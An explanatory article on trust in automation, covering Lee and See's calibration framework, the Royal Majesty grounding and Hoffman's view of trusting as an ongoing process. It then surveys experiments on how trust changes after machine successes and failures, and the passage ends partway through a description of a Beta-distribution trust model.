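# Trust in automation as an ongoing process of trusting

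## What is trust in automation, and why does it matter?

Trust in automation is a person's expectation that a machine will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The machine may be an autopilot, a factory alarm, a navigation app or an AI system that reads X-rays. Psychologists and engineers study this expectation because it influences how people use the machine, and because trusting a machine too much or too little can do serious harm. People follow automation that has failed, and they switch off automation that would have helped them.

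Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define automation as any technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". They credit the engineer Thomas Sheridan with suggesting, in 1975, that trust may shape relations between people and machines as it does relations between people. They argue that trust matters because it guides people's decisions to rely on machines they cannot fully understand. No officer on a ship's bridge, for example, can follow everything that a modern navigation system does.

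### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or a person acting on someone's behalf. There would be nothing to trust if the outcome were certain, and trust would hardly matter if the individual had nothing to lose. The definition is older than today's AI but is still used. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which deals with how researchers measure trust in AI-assisted decisions, applies a slightly shortened version to AI systems.

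In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) offer a rival definition from management research, with colleagues, managers and employees in mind. They define trust as a person's "willingness to be vulnerable" to what someone else does, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. They stress that being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. They also limit the definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition", which suits a coworker better than an autopilot, so applying it to machines stretches it somewhat.

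The two definitions refer to different steps in a sequence that Lee and See borrow from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. For example, a driver believes that her navigation app has current traffic data, so she expects it to get her to work on time, decides to follow it, and makes the turns it suggests. Lee and See call her expectation trust, while Mayer and colleagues call her decision trust. Making the turns is reliance. Automation researchers commonly use the word trust only for the attitude, according to *Proactive Computing* (2026), a paper on software that acts without waiting for a request.

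Trust and reliance need separate names because a person can have either without the other. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, but stays on her usual road. She is not necessarily being hypocritical. In the paper's account, people compare what they expect with the machine to what they expect without it, and she may simply be confident about her usual road. The same driver might rely on an app she doesn't trust, one that has already misled her twice, if she were in an unfamiliar city at night and had no other way to find her hotel.

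Mayer and colleagues make a similar point about people. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, and her behavior would look like trust to an observer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several influences on reliance besides trust, including saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring what a system can do. Lee and See add that an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Researchers therefore cannot be sure how much people trust a machine from their behavior alone, or how they will behave from what they say alone.

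### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley of Honeywell named the ways people's use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring the machine properly or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See, for example, describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits.

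False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers produce so many of them because they set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1 in 100 of the healthy checks. Operators will then hear about ten false alarms for each true one. They have good reason to take the alarm less seriously, and they may well ignore it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

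The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of misuse. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated it and detailed the sequence in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on June 9, 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading, with no correction for wind or current. It signaled the change with one second of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check whether the receiver had marked its data as invalid, so it kept steering by the estimates. The wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west-southwest while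 the map display showed it on course.

Most of the crew's checks depended on the same faulty data. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, using coordinates from the GPS receiver. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate diverged, but both now came from the same speed and compass readings, so they were bound to agree. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position where the ship grounded. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the GPS against Loran-C.

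There were also warnings outside the bridge. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and took it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and then blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer took no action. At 10:25 p.m. on June 10 the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was injured. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB, the crew had failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, though Lee and See, who open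 their review with the case, give 24.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists "overreliance" first, followed by the cruise line's inadequate training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on what he and the lookouts could see. Some of these are closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. The investigators inferred overreliance from what the officers did and neglected to do, and they were more tentative about the officers' trust. The GPS had performed well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded from this record that they no longer needed a second source of position. If so, their trust had a reasonable basis, but it failed them because they did not adjust it when the condition of the equipment changed within an hour of leaving port.

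### Calibration

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a machine's capability. They graph capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, lies above the line and may lead to misuse. Distrust, where trust falls short of capability, lies below the line and may lead to disuse. Neither outcome is certain, because trust is only one of the influences on reliance.

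Suppose the driver's app gets her to work on time on 80 of 100 mornings. If she expects it to succeed on 80, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 95, she overtrusts it by 15 points, and if she expects 50, she distrusts it by 30.

But suppose the route followed the highway on 75 of those mornings and went through the old town on the other 25. The app succeeded on 72 of the highway mornings, or 96 percent, and on 8 of the old-town mornings, or 32 percent. The total is still 80. A driver who expects 80 percent success everywhere is calibrated to the app as a whole, but she trusts it 16 points too little on the highway and 48 points too much in the old town.

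Lee and See anticipated this difficulty. They ask for specificity and resolution as well as calibration. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions or modes of a machine, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The driver's trust in the example lacks functional specificity, and the trust of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers lacked temporal specificity. Resolution means that a large change in capability produces a correspondingly large change in trust. A system's competence envelope is the range of tasks and conditions within which it performs well. The old town lies outside the app's envelope. The ship's navigation system left its envelope when the antenna cable came loose, with very little to alert the crew.

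The goal of calibrated trust has spread from cockpits and ships' bridges to AI, though some critics doubt that designers should aim for it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) takes appropriate reliance as the goal, as Lee and See did, and examines whether people's trust and reliance follow a system's capability under the conditions they actually meet. A high or low overall rating does not show this. XAI, or explainable AI, refers to AI systems and methods meant to show users how or why a system produced an output. Explanations that work as intended should help people recognize when to rely on an output.

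Trust matters more with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor to take actions rather than only give advice. The user may see little of the work before it is finished. *Proactive Computing* points out that when software acts without a request, users have to believe that it has read the situation correctly and is serving their interests, and that a few badly timed interventions can quickly destroy that belief.

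### The question in dispute

Robert Hoffman, an experimental psychologist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, has argued with several colleagues that this way of thinking about trust needs more than refinement. The University of West Florida staff profiles *Dr. Robert Hoffman* and *Dr. Matthew Johnson* give some of the two men's background. Hoffman co-edited a department on human-centered computing in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* for twenty years and published 70 essays there. Johnson, a former naval aviator and one of Hoffman's regular co-authors, works at the same institute on how people and machines can operate as teams. Hoffman's other regular co-authors include Jeffrey Bradshaw, who studies software agents, and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for research on how experts make decisions.

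Hoffman's field is cognitive systems engineering, which Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded in the early 1980s. Its practitioners study people and their machines as one unit. According to Linköping University's introduction to the field, they care more about how well the whole system performs than about how its parts interact. On this view, the officers, the GPS receiver, the autopilot and the alarm on the *Royal Majesty* made up a single system for keeping the ship on course, so asking only how much the officers trusted the GPS would leave out most of what went wrong.

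Researchers often measure trust by having participants work with a machine and then fill in a questionnaire, which gives each of them a trust score. *Proactive Computing* cites a review of 116 ways of measuring trust in automation, including questionnaires, records of behavior and physiological readings, and takes this variety to show that trust is "not a single scalar", or single number. The variety alone doesn't prove this, since there are many kinds of thermometer and temperature is still one number. Lee and See already describe trust as an attitude that changes with experience, although their graph gives it a single level at any one time.

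Hoffman and colleagues hold that a person trusts and mistrusts the same machine in many ways, and that these change with the task, the circumstances and the person's experience. Researchers disagree about whether trust is a level that can be measured once.

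## What do Hoffman and colleagues mean by "trusting"?

Hoffman, Lee and colleagues (2009) made an early version of the argument in *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains*, a magazine essay on computer security. They asked how people can go on working over networks that an attacker may already have corrupted. Security staff patch one hole and hackers find another, so the "window of vulnerability never closes". People working on such a network can never declare it safe, and a single decision to trust it or not is of little use to them.

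The essay came from within the field. Its second author, Lee, also co-wrote Lee and See, and another author, David Woods, is a founder of cognitive systems engineering. They still write of calibrating trust as a goal, which Hoffman objected to only later.

### A family of relations

Hoffman and colleagues find more agreement about trust than they expected. They describe trust as having aspects of an attitude, an attribution, an expectation, a feeling or belief, an intention and a personality trait. They add that people judging a colleague or a machine often work out which roles and tasks it can handle, without reaching an overall verdict.

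Trust is therefore "a family of relations, certainly not a single relation". These relations differ in what the trust is about (information, valuables or actions), whether it runs one way or both ways, and whether it is general or conditional. Hoffman and colleagues describe seven, both between people and between a person and a machine. The table gives the machine version of each, with an invented example.

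| Kind | What the user believes about the machine | How certain the user is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust (faith) | It follows directions and its actions are correct | Certain | A new clerk files whatever totals the accounting software produces |
| Skeptical trust | Some of its actions may be correct | Somewhat certain | An editor reads each suggestion from a grammar checker before accepting it |
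| Circumscribed trust | It is correct for now, or for one class of functions | Certain within those limits | A farmer lets a tractor steer itself along straight rows but takes the wheel to turn |
| Contingent trust | It is correct in some circumstances | Certain when the circumstances are right | A driver uses lane-keeping on dry, well-marked roads and never in snow |
| Antitrust | Some of its actions may be correct, but others will be wrong | Certain that it will fail, frustrate and force workarounds | A teacher brings printed slides because the classroom projector keeps breaking down |
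| Swift trust | The user has to take its actions as correct because the situation is urgent | Somewhat certain | A bystander follows the spoken instructions of a defibrillator |
| Swift antitrust | Any of its actions may be wrong | Certain that it will mislead | A bank teller stops believing the balances on screen after hearing that hackers are in the system |

These kinds of trust can overlap because they vary in how sure the user is, how far the trust extends, and how it came about, and one person's trust can be described in all three ways. The farmer's trust is circumscribed, but if he also keeps glancing back at the rows, it is skeptical too. Skeptical trust and antitrust are especially similar. In both cases, the user thinks some of the machine's actions may be correct. The main difference is in what the user expects of the other actions and how they prepare for them.

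The essay is also inconsistent about antitrust. In one passage the authors equate antitrust with unjustified mistrust, and skeptical trust with justified trust. But whether mistrust is justified depends on the machine's record. If the projector has failed in nine of the last ten lessons, the teacher's antitrust is justified.

Elsewhere Hoffman and colleagues treat justification as a separate question, so that both trust and distrust can be justified or unjustified, which works better. Novices who think computers are infallible need help moving from unjustified trust toward justified distrust. Experienced workers can become jaded and may need help moving from unjustified distrust toward justified trust. The authors blame both errors partly on machines built so that users cannot see what governs the machine's behavior, a principle they name Mr. Weasley's Law after the Harry Potter character.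 Such users still form a theory of how the machine works, but it is usually incomplete.

### The forecasters who said "Never!"

The essay's evidence for antitrust comes from weather forecasters. When researchers asked them "Do you trust your technology?", many immediately answered "Never!" The researchers (Hoffman, Coffey and colleagues, 2006, *A Method for Eliciting, Preserving, and Sharing the Knowledge of Forecasters*) were trying to record what experienced forecasters knew before they retired or moved to other posts, not to run an experiment on trust. The 2009 essay does not report how many forecasters gave this answer or what they then did with their computers.

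Hoffman and colleagues describe how antitrust can lead people to adapt to a technology by expecting it to break down and devising workarounds. These people are still using the technology. A forecaster who says "Never!" may be one of them, but would presumably circle 1 on a seven-point trust scale, as would a colleague who refuses to open the software. A researcher who saw only the ratings might expect that neither of them uses it.

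A middling score can mislead just as badly. A forecaster might rate her computer guidance 6 for tomorrow's temperature, 2 for snowfall and 1 for coastal fog, which gives the same average as a colleague who rates it 3 for everything. But she will follow the guidance on temperature and overrule it on fog, while he will hesitate over every forecast.

However, the anecdote doesn't show that the real forecasters made such distinctions. They gave a sweeping answer to a sweeping question, which is some evidence that people do hold an overall attitude toward their technology, or at least that they enjoy expressing one. They probably went back to their screens afterward, and if so, their answer was a poor guide to their reliance, but that doesn't show that they had no single attitude.

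### From a noun to a verb

Hoffman and colleagues suggest thinking of trust as a verb. Any relation in the table can turn into another. A novice's swift trust may become contingent trust as she sees the machine in different circumstances. Trust can hold steady for a time, or look independent of context, but Hoffman and colleagues regard this as temporary. People have to maintain and manage trust, and they can also maintain mistrust.

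These changes are hard to follow for two reasons. People may keep relying on a machine to the same degree while their trust in it shifts, and then change their behavior all at once, which is a threshold effect. Also, the performance of some machines is visible only while someone is relying on them.

Suppose an operator uses an automatic controller whenever her trust in it is above 60 on a scale of 100. After a few errors her trust falls from 90 to 65, but she keeps using the controller, so an observer notices no change. One more error lowers her trust to 55, and she switches to manual control. Engineers repair the controller the next day, but her trust stays at 55 because she has stopped using it and can't see that it has improved.

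Hoffman, Johnson, Bradshaw and Al Underbrink developed the theory in a 2013 essay, which shares the title *Trust in Automation* with Lee and See's review. They start from the premises that trust is complex and dynamic, and that users always hold some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust. They also distinguish default, deliberative, expert and negative modes of trusting.

Hoffman returned to these ideas with other colleagues in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to evaluating AI systems that explain their outputs. It describes something close to the first two modes. Some users trust by default, taking a computer's claims as true because they come from a computer. Others deliberate, looking for empirical reasons before they trust. Expert trusting suggests a user with long experience of the machine, though the jaded workers in the 2009 essay show that experience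 can also mislead people. Negative trusting covers mistrust and distrust, each of which has its own varieties in the 2018 guide.

The guide's most definite claim is that users mix trust and mistrust. A user may trust a system for some tasks and goals while mistrusting it for others, which the guide calls "undoubtedly the norm" in complex workplaces. It cites earlier work for this but gives no figures. The claim is easy to believe of a weather office or a ship's bridge, but "always" is a strong word for a premise about every user.

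Hoffman and his co-authors conclude from this that trusting "will always be exploratory". Their reasoning seems to be that if the mixture always includes some unjustified trust or mistrust, and the task and conditions keep changing, users can never finish correcting it. They have to keep finding out where the machine works and where it does not, so it would be a mistake to aim for one stable level of trust. Users must even learn when to distrust a machine that is working exactly as it should, such as the autopilot of the *Royal Majesty*, which did what its manufacturer had programmed it to do.

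The conclusion is false as a description of how people behave. The ship's officers had stopped cross-checking their position, and millions of people ride elevators without testing their limits. The claim makes more sense as advice, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* partly presents it that way, saying that exploration "cannot and should not" aim at single stable states. The advice is good when users do not yet know a system's competence envelope, or when software updates may have changed it. It is much weaker for an elevator, where more exploring would take time and probably teach the rider nothing.

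Hoffman has since described trusting as "emergent", including in the title of his 2017 chapter "A Taxonomy of Emergent Trusting in the Human–Machine Relationship". An emergent property belongs to a whole system and arises from the way its parts interact, as a traffic jam arises from the interactions of many cars. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) presents this idea as an alternative to lists of factors that influence trust and to proposals for how designers can build trust into a product. The idea fits Hoffman's background in cognitive systems engineering. If trusting grows out of months of shared work, designers can encourage it but cannot build it into a product. However, describing trusting as emergent is not enough to predict when it will grow or fail to grow.

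### One user, one machine, one month

*Metrics for Explainable AI* sketches how one user's trust might develop. A cautious user receives a good explanation and develops justified trust in an image classifier. Then the classifier makes a mistake that no human would make, and the user starts to doubt all its classifications, including the many that are still correct. Further explanations and some exploration restore appropriate trust. A longer invented example can cover more of the seven kinds.

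Maria is a hospital pharmacist. The hospital gives her an AI system that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and wrong doses. Two colleagues are out sick, the line is long, and the hospital has approved the system, so she accepts its results without checking them. This is swift trust, based mostly on urgency and authority.

By the third the line is shorter, and she looks up every verdict in her reference books. She now thinks the system may well be right but accepts nothing without checking it, so her trust is skeptical. The system is right about drug combinations for adults 40 times out of 40. From the tenth she accepts those verdicts without looking them up but still works out every child's dose herself, so her trust has become circumscribed.

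On the fifteenth, the system approves a dose for a baby that is more than twice the correct amount. Maria catches the error by calculating the dose herself. She enters a state of antitrust, in which she is sure the system will fail again. For several days she rechecks everything, including results for adults, and keeps a paper list of the system's results. Her mistrust is justified for children's doses, where she has just seen a serious error. It is largely unjustified for adult drug combinations, where the system's record is as good as it was the day before. She holds justified and unjustified mistrust at the same time, as the mixture premise predicts.

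On the nineteenth she enters made-up prescriptions to find out what went wrong. Hoffman calls this kind of probing "active exploration for trusting". The baby weighed 22 pounds, or 10 kilograms, but a nurse had typed "22" and the system had read it as kilograms. When the weights are in the right unit, the system's doses match hers every time. She begins accepting its doses for children whenever the chart shows that someone has confirmed the unit, which is contingent trust.

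On the twenty-fifth, a message warns that an overnight update has damaged the drug database. Within a minute, Maria stops believing any of the system's verdicts, which is an example of swift antitrust. Technicians restore the database on the twenty-seventh, and after a day of spot checks she returns to her earlier habits. By the end of the month, her trust is circumscribed for drug combinations and contingent for children's doses. She has never trusted the system unconditionally, though a trainee might.

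### Three claims in one

The argument for trusting as an ongoing process contains three claims that need different evidence, though Maria's month does not separate them. We can write a person's trust in a given machine as T(k, t), where k is the task and its conditions and t is the time.

The first claim is that trust changes over time. To show this, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly. Comparing novices with veterans on a single day would not be enough, because the people who stay in a job may have been more trusting from the start. Few in the field dispute the claim. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces work on the dynamics of trust between people and machines to a model that Bonnie Muir published in 1987.

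The second claim is that trust differs by task, so that T varies with k. To show this, researchers need separate ratings from the same people for several tasks on the same machine, at about the same time. The ratings also have to differ by more than repeated answers to the same question would. This too is common ground. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, write that researchers agree that trusting always involves a goal and a context. Someone might trust an experienced dentist with a root canal but not with heart surgery, and an AI health coach with their cholesterol but not with their love life.

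The third claim is that trust is several things, so a single number T would leave out something that matters even for one task at one moment. Neither of the other claims supports this, because a quantity can vary and still be one quantity, as a river's depth does with the season and from bank to bank. The third claim needs evidence that people with the same T differ in some other way that affects what they do. This claim is the most distinctive part of Hoffman's theory and the hardest to establish.

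Some of the apparent variety in trust comes from the vocabulary. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, complain that constructs, models and questionnaires have proliferated. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and sorted the many terms related to appropriate trust into beliefs, intentions and actions. The 2009 essay's list of aspects, which includes an attitude, an intention and a trait, could be sorted similarly. If researchers gave each of these its own name, they would have many things to study, but trust might still be only one of them.

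The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo doubts that trust is a relation. *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (Taddeo, 2017) describes it as a property of relations such as communication or delegation that changes how they go. For example, if Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is closed, the relation between them is communication, and because Bob trusts her, he might plan dinner without walking down the road to check. On this account, the seven rows of the table are seven ways of delegating work to a machine. That is compatible with much of what Hoffman describes, but not with counting the rows as seven relations.

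### Can an attitude do the same work?

A defender of Lee and See can accept the first two claims and still use the noun "trust", because attitudes can change and be very specific. A person may love coffee at breakfast and dislike it at night. Lee and See already say that trust should apply to particular functions and change with a machine's capability.

The psychologists Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir included more of this in their 2015 model of trust in automation. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes the model's three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's fairly stable tendency to trust automation in general. Situational trust depends on both the person and the surroundings. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a paper on power-grid operators, describes learned trust as an "evaluation of a system over time". Maria's habits,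 her short-staffed first day and her 40 checked verdicts all fit into this model.

Much of the seven-part table fits too. Unconditional trust looks like a high level of trust, and skeptical trust like a middling one. Circumscribed and contingent trust are high for some values of k and lower for others. The row on swift trust may describe reliance under pressure more than trust, because the user "has to" take the machine's actions as correct while feeling only somewhat certain of them. One could graph Maria's trust over the month as two lines, one for adults and one for children, rising and falling with the date.

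Hoffman and colleagues could answer that the graph omits the evidence behind each rating. On both the first and the tenth of the month, Maria accepts the system's verdicts on adults without checking them, and she might rate her trust at 5 out of 7 each time. But on the first she has no evidence of her own, and by the tenth she has 40 correct verdicts. A single error would probably reduce her trust much more on the first.

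For example, suppose one user has seen a machine succeed on 4 of 5 tasks and another has seen it succeed on 40 of 50. If they judge only by what they have seen, both expect it to succeed 80 percent of the time. After each sees one more failure, the first user's estimate falls to 4 out of 6, or 67 percent, and the second's falls to 40 out of 51, or 78 percent. Their estimates now differ by about 12 points, though they started out equal.

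Any theory that describes trust by its level alone has this gap, but the gap is easy to repair. Someone who defends the view that trust is an attitude can add a second number for the weight of evidence behind the first. The two users then have ordinary beliefs that they hold more or less firmly. The reply shows only that one number is too few, and seven kinds of trusting may still be unnecessary.

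The example of the operator with the broken controller gives Hoffman a better reply. Her trust stayed low because she had stopped using the machine, and so had stopped learning about it. A series of trust ratings would stay flat at 55 without showing why. To explain the ratings, a researcher has to know whether she was relying on the controller, checking it or avoiding it. What people do with a machine determines much of the evidence they get about it, and that evidence shapes what they do next. "Trusting" is a reasonable name for this whole cycle. People who define trust as an attitude can also describe the cycle, with trust and reliance as separate parts of it, but they cannot study it by measuring the attitude alone. Lee, who helped write the 2009 essay, evidently saw no conflict between the two views.

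### Evidence that trust is more than one thing

The third claim also has some direct evidence. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether distrust is just the low end of trust. They showed each of 1,485 people in the United States a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other, where either the car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk or the chatbot gave wrong answers to easy questions, such as that the sky is brown. After each video, participants filled in a widely used 12-item questionnaire by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury. Seven items are statements of trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five are statements of distrust. Jian and colleagues had concluded in 2000 that all twelve measure one thing.

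The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed number of underlying factors can reproduce the correlations among the answers. On one common index of fit, where .95 or more is good, a one-factor model scored .887 and a two-factor model scored .952. On another, where lower is better and the researchers wanted less than .06, the two-factor model improved the score from .157 to .103 but still missed the target. Trust and distrust scores were closely linked but not interchangeable. Their correlation was −.70, so each accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

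The participants' emotions also suggest that distrust is not simply the opposite of trust. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. If trust and distrust were simple opposites, the two correlations in each pair should be about the same size.

The wording of the items could also explain the split between trust and distrust. All the trust items are worded positively, and all the distrust items are worded negatively. Some people readily agree with favorable statements but reject unfavorable ones less firmly, and that habit alone can separate the items into two groups. It could also affect the emotion results, since that questionnaire consists of positive and negative words too.

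The study does have an advantage over the story of the forecasters, because each person rated one short episode and the task stayed nearly fixed. A forecaster might seem to trust and distrust her computer at once only because she is thinking of temperature when she answers one question and fog when she answers another, which would be the second claim again. But the participants in the study only watched. They had nothing to lose if the AI failed, and no chance to check its work or find a way around it.

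This last limitation matters because distrust may serve a different purpose from trust. Scharowski and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that both help people cope with uncertainty. Trust encourages people to take a risk, and distrust prompts them to protect themselves, as the teacher does by printing her slides and Maria does with her paper list. If two people gave a machine the same low trust rating, and only the one with the higher distrust score prepared for its failures, that would be good evidence that antitrust is more than a lack of trust, though it would support only two kinds of trusting, not seven.

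## How does trust change as people see a machine succeed and fail?

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray tracked people's trust in a machine from trial to trial as the machine succeeded and failed. They used a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats liquid food to kill germs. Many later experiments copy their method of asking for a trust rating after every trial.

### The pasteurization plant

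*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could leave each one to an automatic controller or operate it by hand. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after both faults.

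Accounts of the faults differ. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that the pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, also mentions "transient and continuous faults" in the first of its four pasteurization experiments. If the second fault was the continuous one, the drop after trial 40 was a response to a pump that kept failing, and participants had good reason to keep distrusting it.

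Lee and Moray then fitted a time-series model, a formula that predicts each value in a sequence from earlier values and events. Dekarske and colleagues give it as:

Trust(t) = φ₁ · Trust(t−1) + A₁ · Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ · Performance(t−1) + A₂ · Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ · Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number, Performance is how well the plant ran, and Fault records whether the pump failed. The φs and As are numbers that the researchers estimate from the ratings, and a(t) is random variation. The first term carries part of the previous trial's trust into the present one. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and a fault immediately lowers trust by 3 points. If nothing else changes, trust will be 1.8 points lower on the next trial than it would have been without the fault, 1.1 points lower on the one after, and 0.6 points lower on the one after that. Lee found that the effects of a fault were spread over several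 trials in this way.

The dissertation's later experiments included operators' confidence in their own manual control as a factor. Trust, self-confidence and each person's bias together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The driver who trusts her navigation app but stays on her usual road fits this result.

There are reasons to be cautious about this early work. Lee and Moray told participants to rate the plant's predictability and dependability and their faith in it, as well as their trust. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that these instructions encouraged people to tie their trust closely to the plant's performance. A 2021 attempt to replicate a related pasteurizer experiment by Muir and Moray failed, according to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry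 in an online atlas of replications. However, that was a different experiment, and studies of other machines have found the same basic pattern of small gains and large losses.

### Forty recommendations

Two faults in 50 trials give people little practice dealing with errors. Yang and colleagues made errors much more common. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the next 40 trials, they saw two pictures side by side and chose the one they had seen before. A computer aid then recommended left or right, and they could change their answer. After learning whether their answer was correct, they marked their trust in the aid on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". The researchers converted each mark to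 a score out of 100.

The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it would be wrong. The table shows how much their trust changed, on average, after each combination of events.

| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
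| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The two missing combinations, in which people abandoned an answer that the aid had just agreed with, almost never happened.

Failures changed trust much more than successes did. When the person was wrong from start to finish, a bad recommendation lowered trust in the aid by 4.2 points and a good one raised it by 1.6. When the person was right throughout, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. People who weighed every event equally would also show some of this difference, though researchers often call it a negativity bias. For example, someone who has seen a machine succeed on 8 of 10 tasks expects it to succeed 80 percent of the time, so a failure is less expected than a success and changes the estimate more. One more success raises the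 estimate to 9 out of 11, or 82 percent, while a failure lowers it to 8 out of 11, or 73 percent.

The final outcome also affected trust. When the person was right at first and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person switched to the aid's answer and lost the trial, but by 3.7 if they kept their own answer. Yang and colleagues see this as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. They imagine two patients whom a medical system wrongly clears of cancer risk. One insists on a colonoscopy, and it saves his life, while the other can't afford one and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake both times, but the second patient will probably lose more trust in it.

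The larger drop in trust after people follow a wrong recommendation may be less irrational than it looks. Lee and See define trust in terms of whether a machine will help people achieve their goals, and an error that the user can catch threatens those goals less. Participants also chose when to follow the aid, and they may have done so when they felt unsure or trusted it most, so some of the larger drop may come from those circumstances. Good outcomes had no clear added effect on trust. Trust rose by 1.9 points when a correct recommendation led to a correct answer and by 1.6 when the person ignored it and got the trial wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

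People's own ability also mattered. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when the person's first answer had been right and by 4.2 when it had also been wrong, though the evidence for this second difference is weak. Yang and colleagues count these effects as departures from rational judgment, but they too have a sensible explanation. An aid shows more skill by succeeding on a question the person found hard than by succeeding on an easy one.

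The aid's reliability had no significant effect on how much trust changed each time. It did affect people's final level of trust, because a less reliable aid failed more often. After the last trial, mean trust was 56.6 in the group whose aid was 70 percent reliable, 73.8 in the 80 percent group and 81.6 in the 90 percent group.

These final scores are closer together than you would expect from the table. The 90 percent aid had eight more successes and eight fewer failures than the 70 percent aid. At about 1.5 points gained for each success and 4.3 lost for each failure, the two groups should have finished about 46 points apart, but the gap was only 25. One likely reason is that each event changes trust less as people gain experience with the aid.

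### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model with this property. It represents a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Roughly speaking, α is the evidence for the machine and β is the evidence against it. The model's prediction of trust is the average of the curve:

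trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, the success weight, to α. Each failure adds the failure weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before seeing the machine at work.

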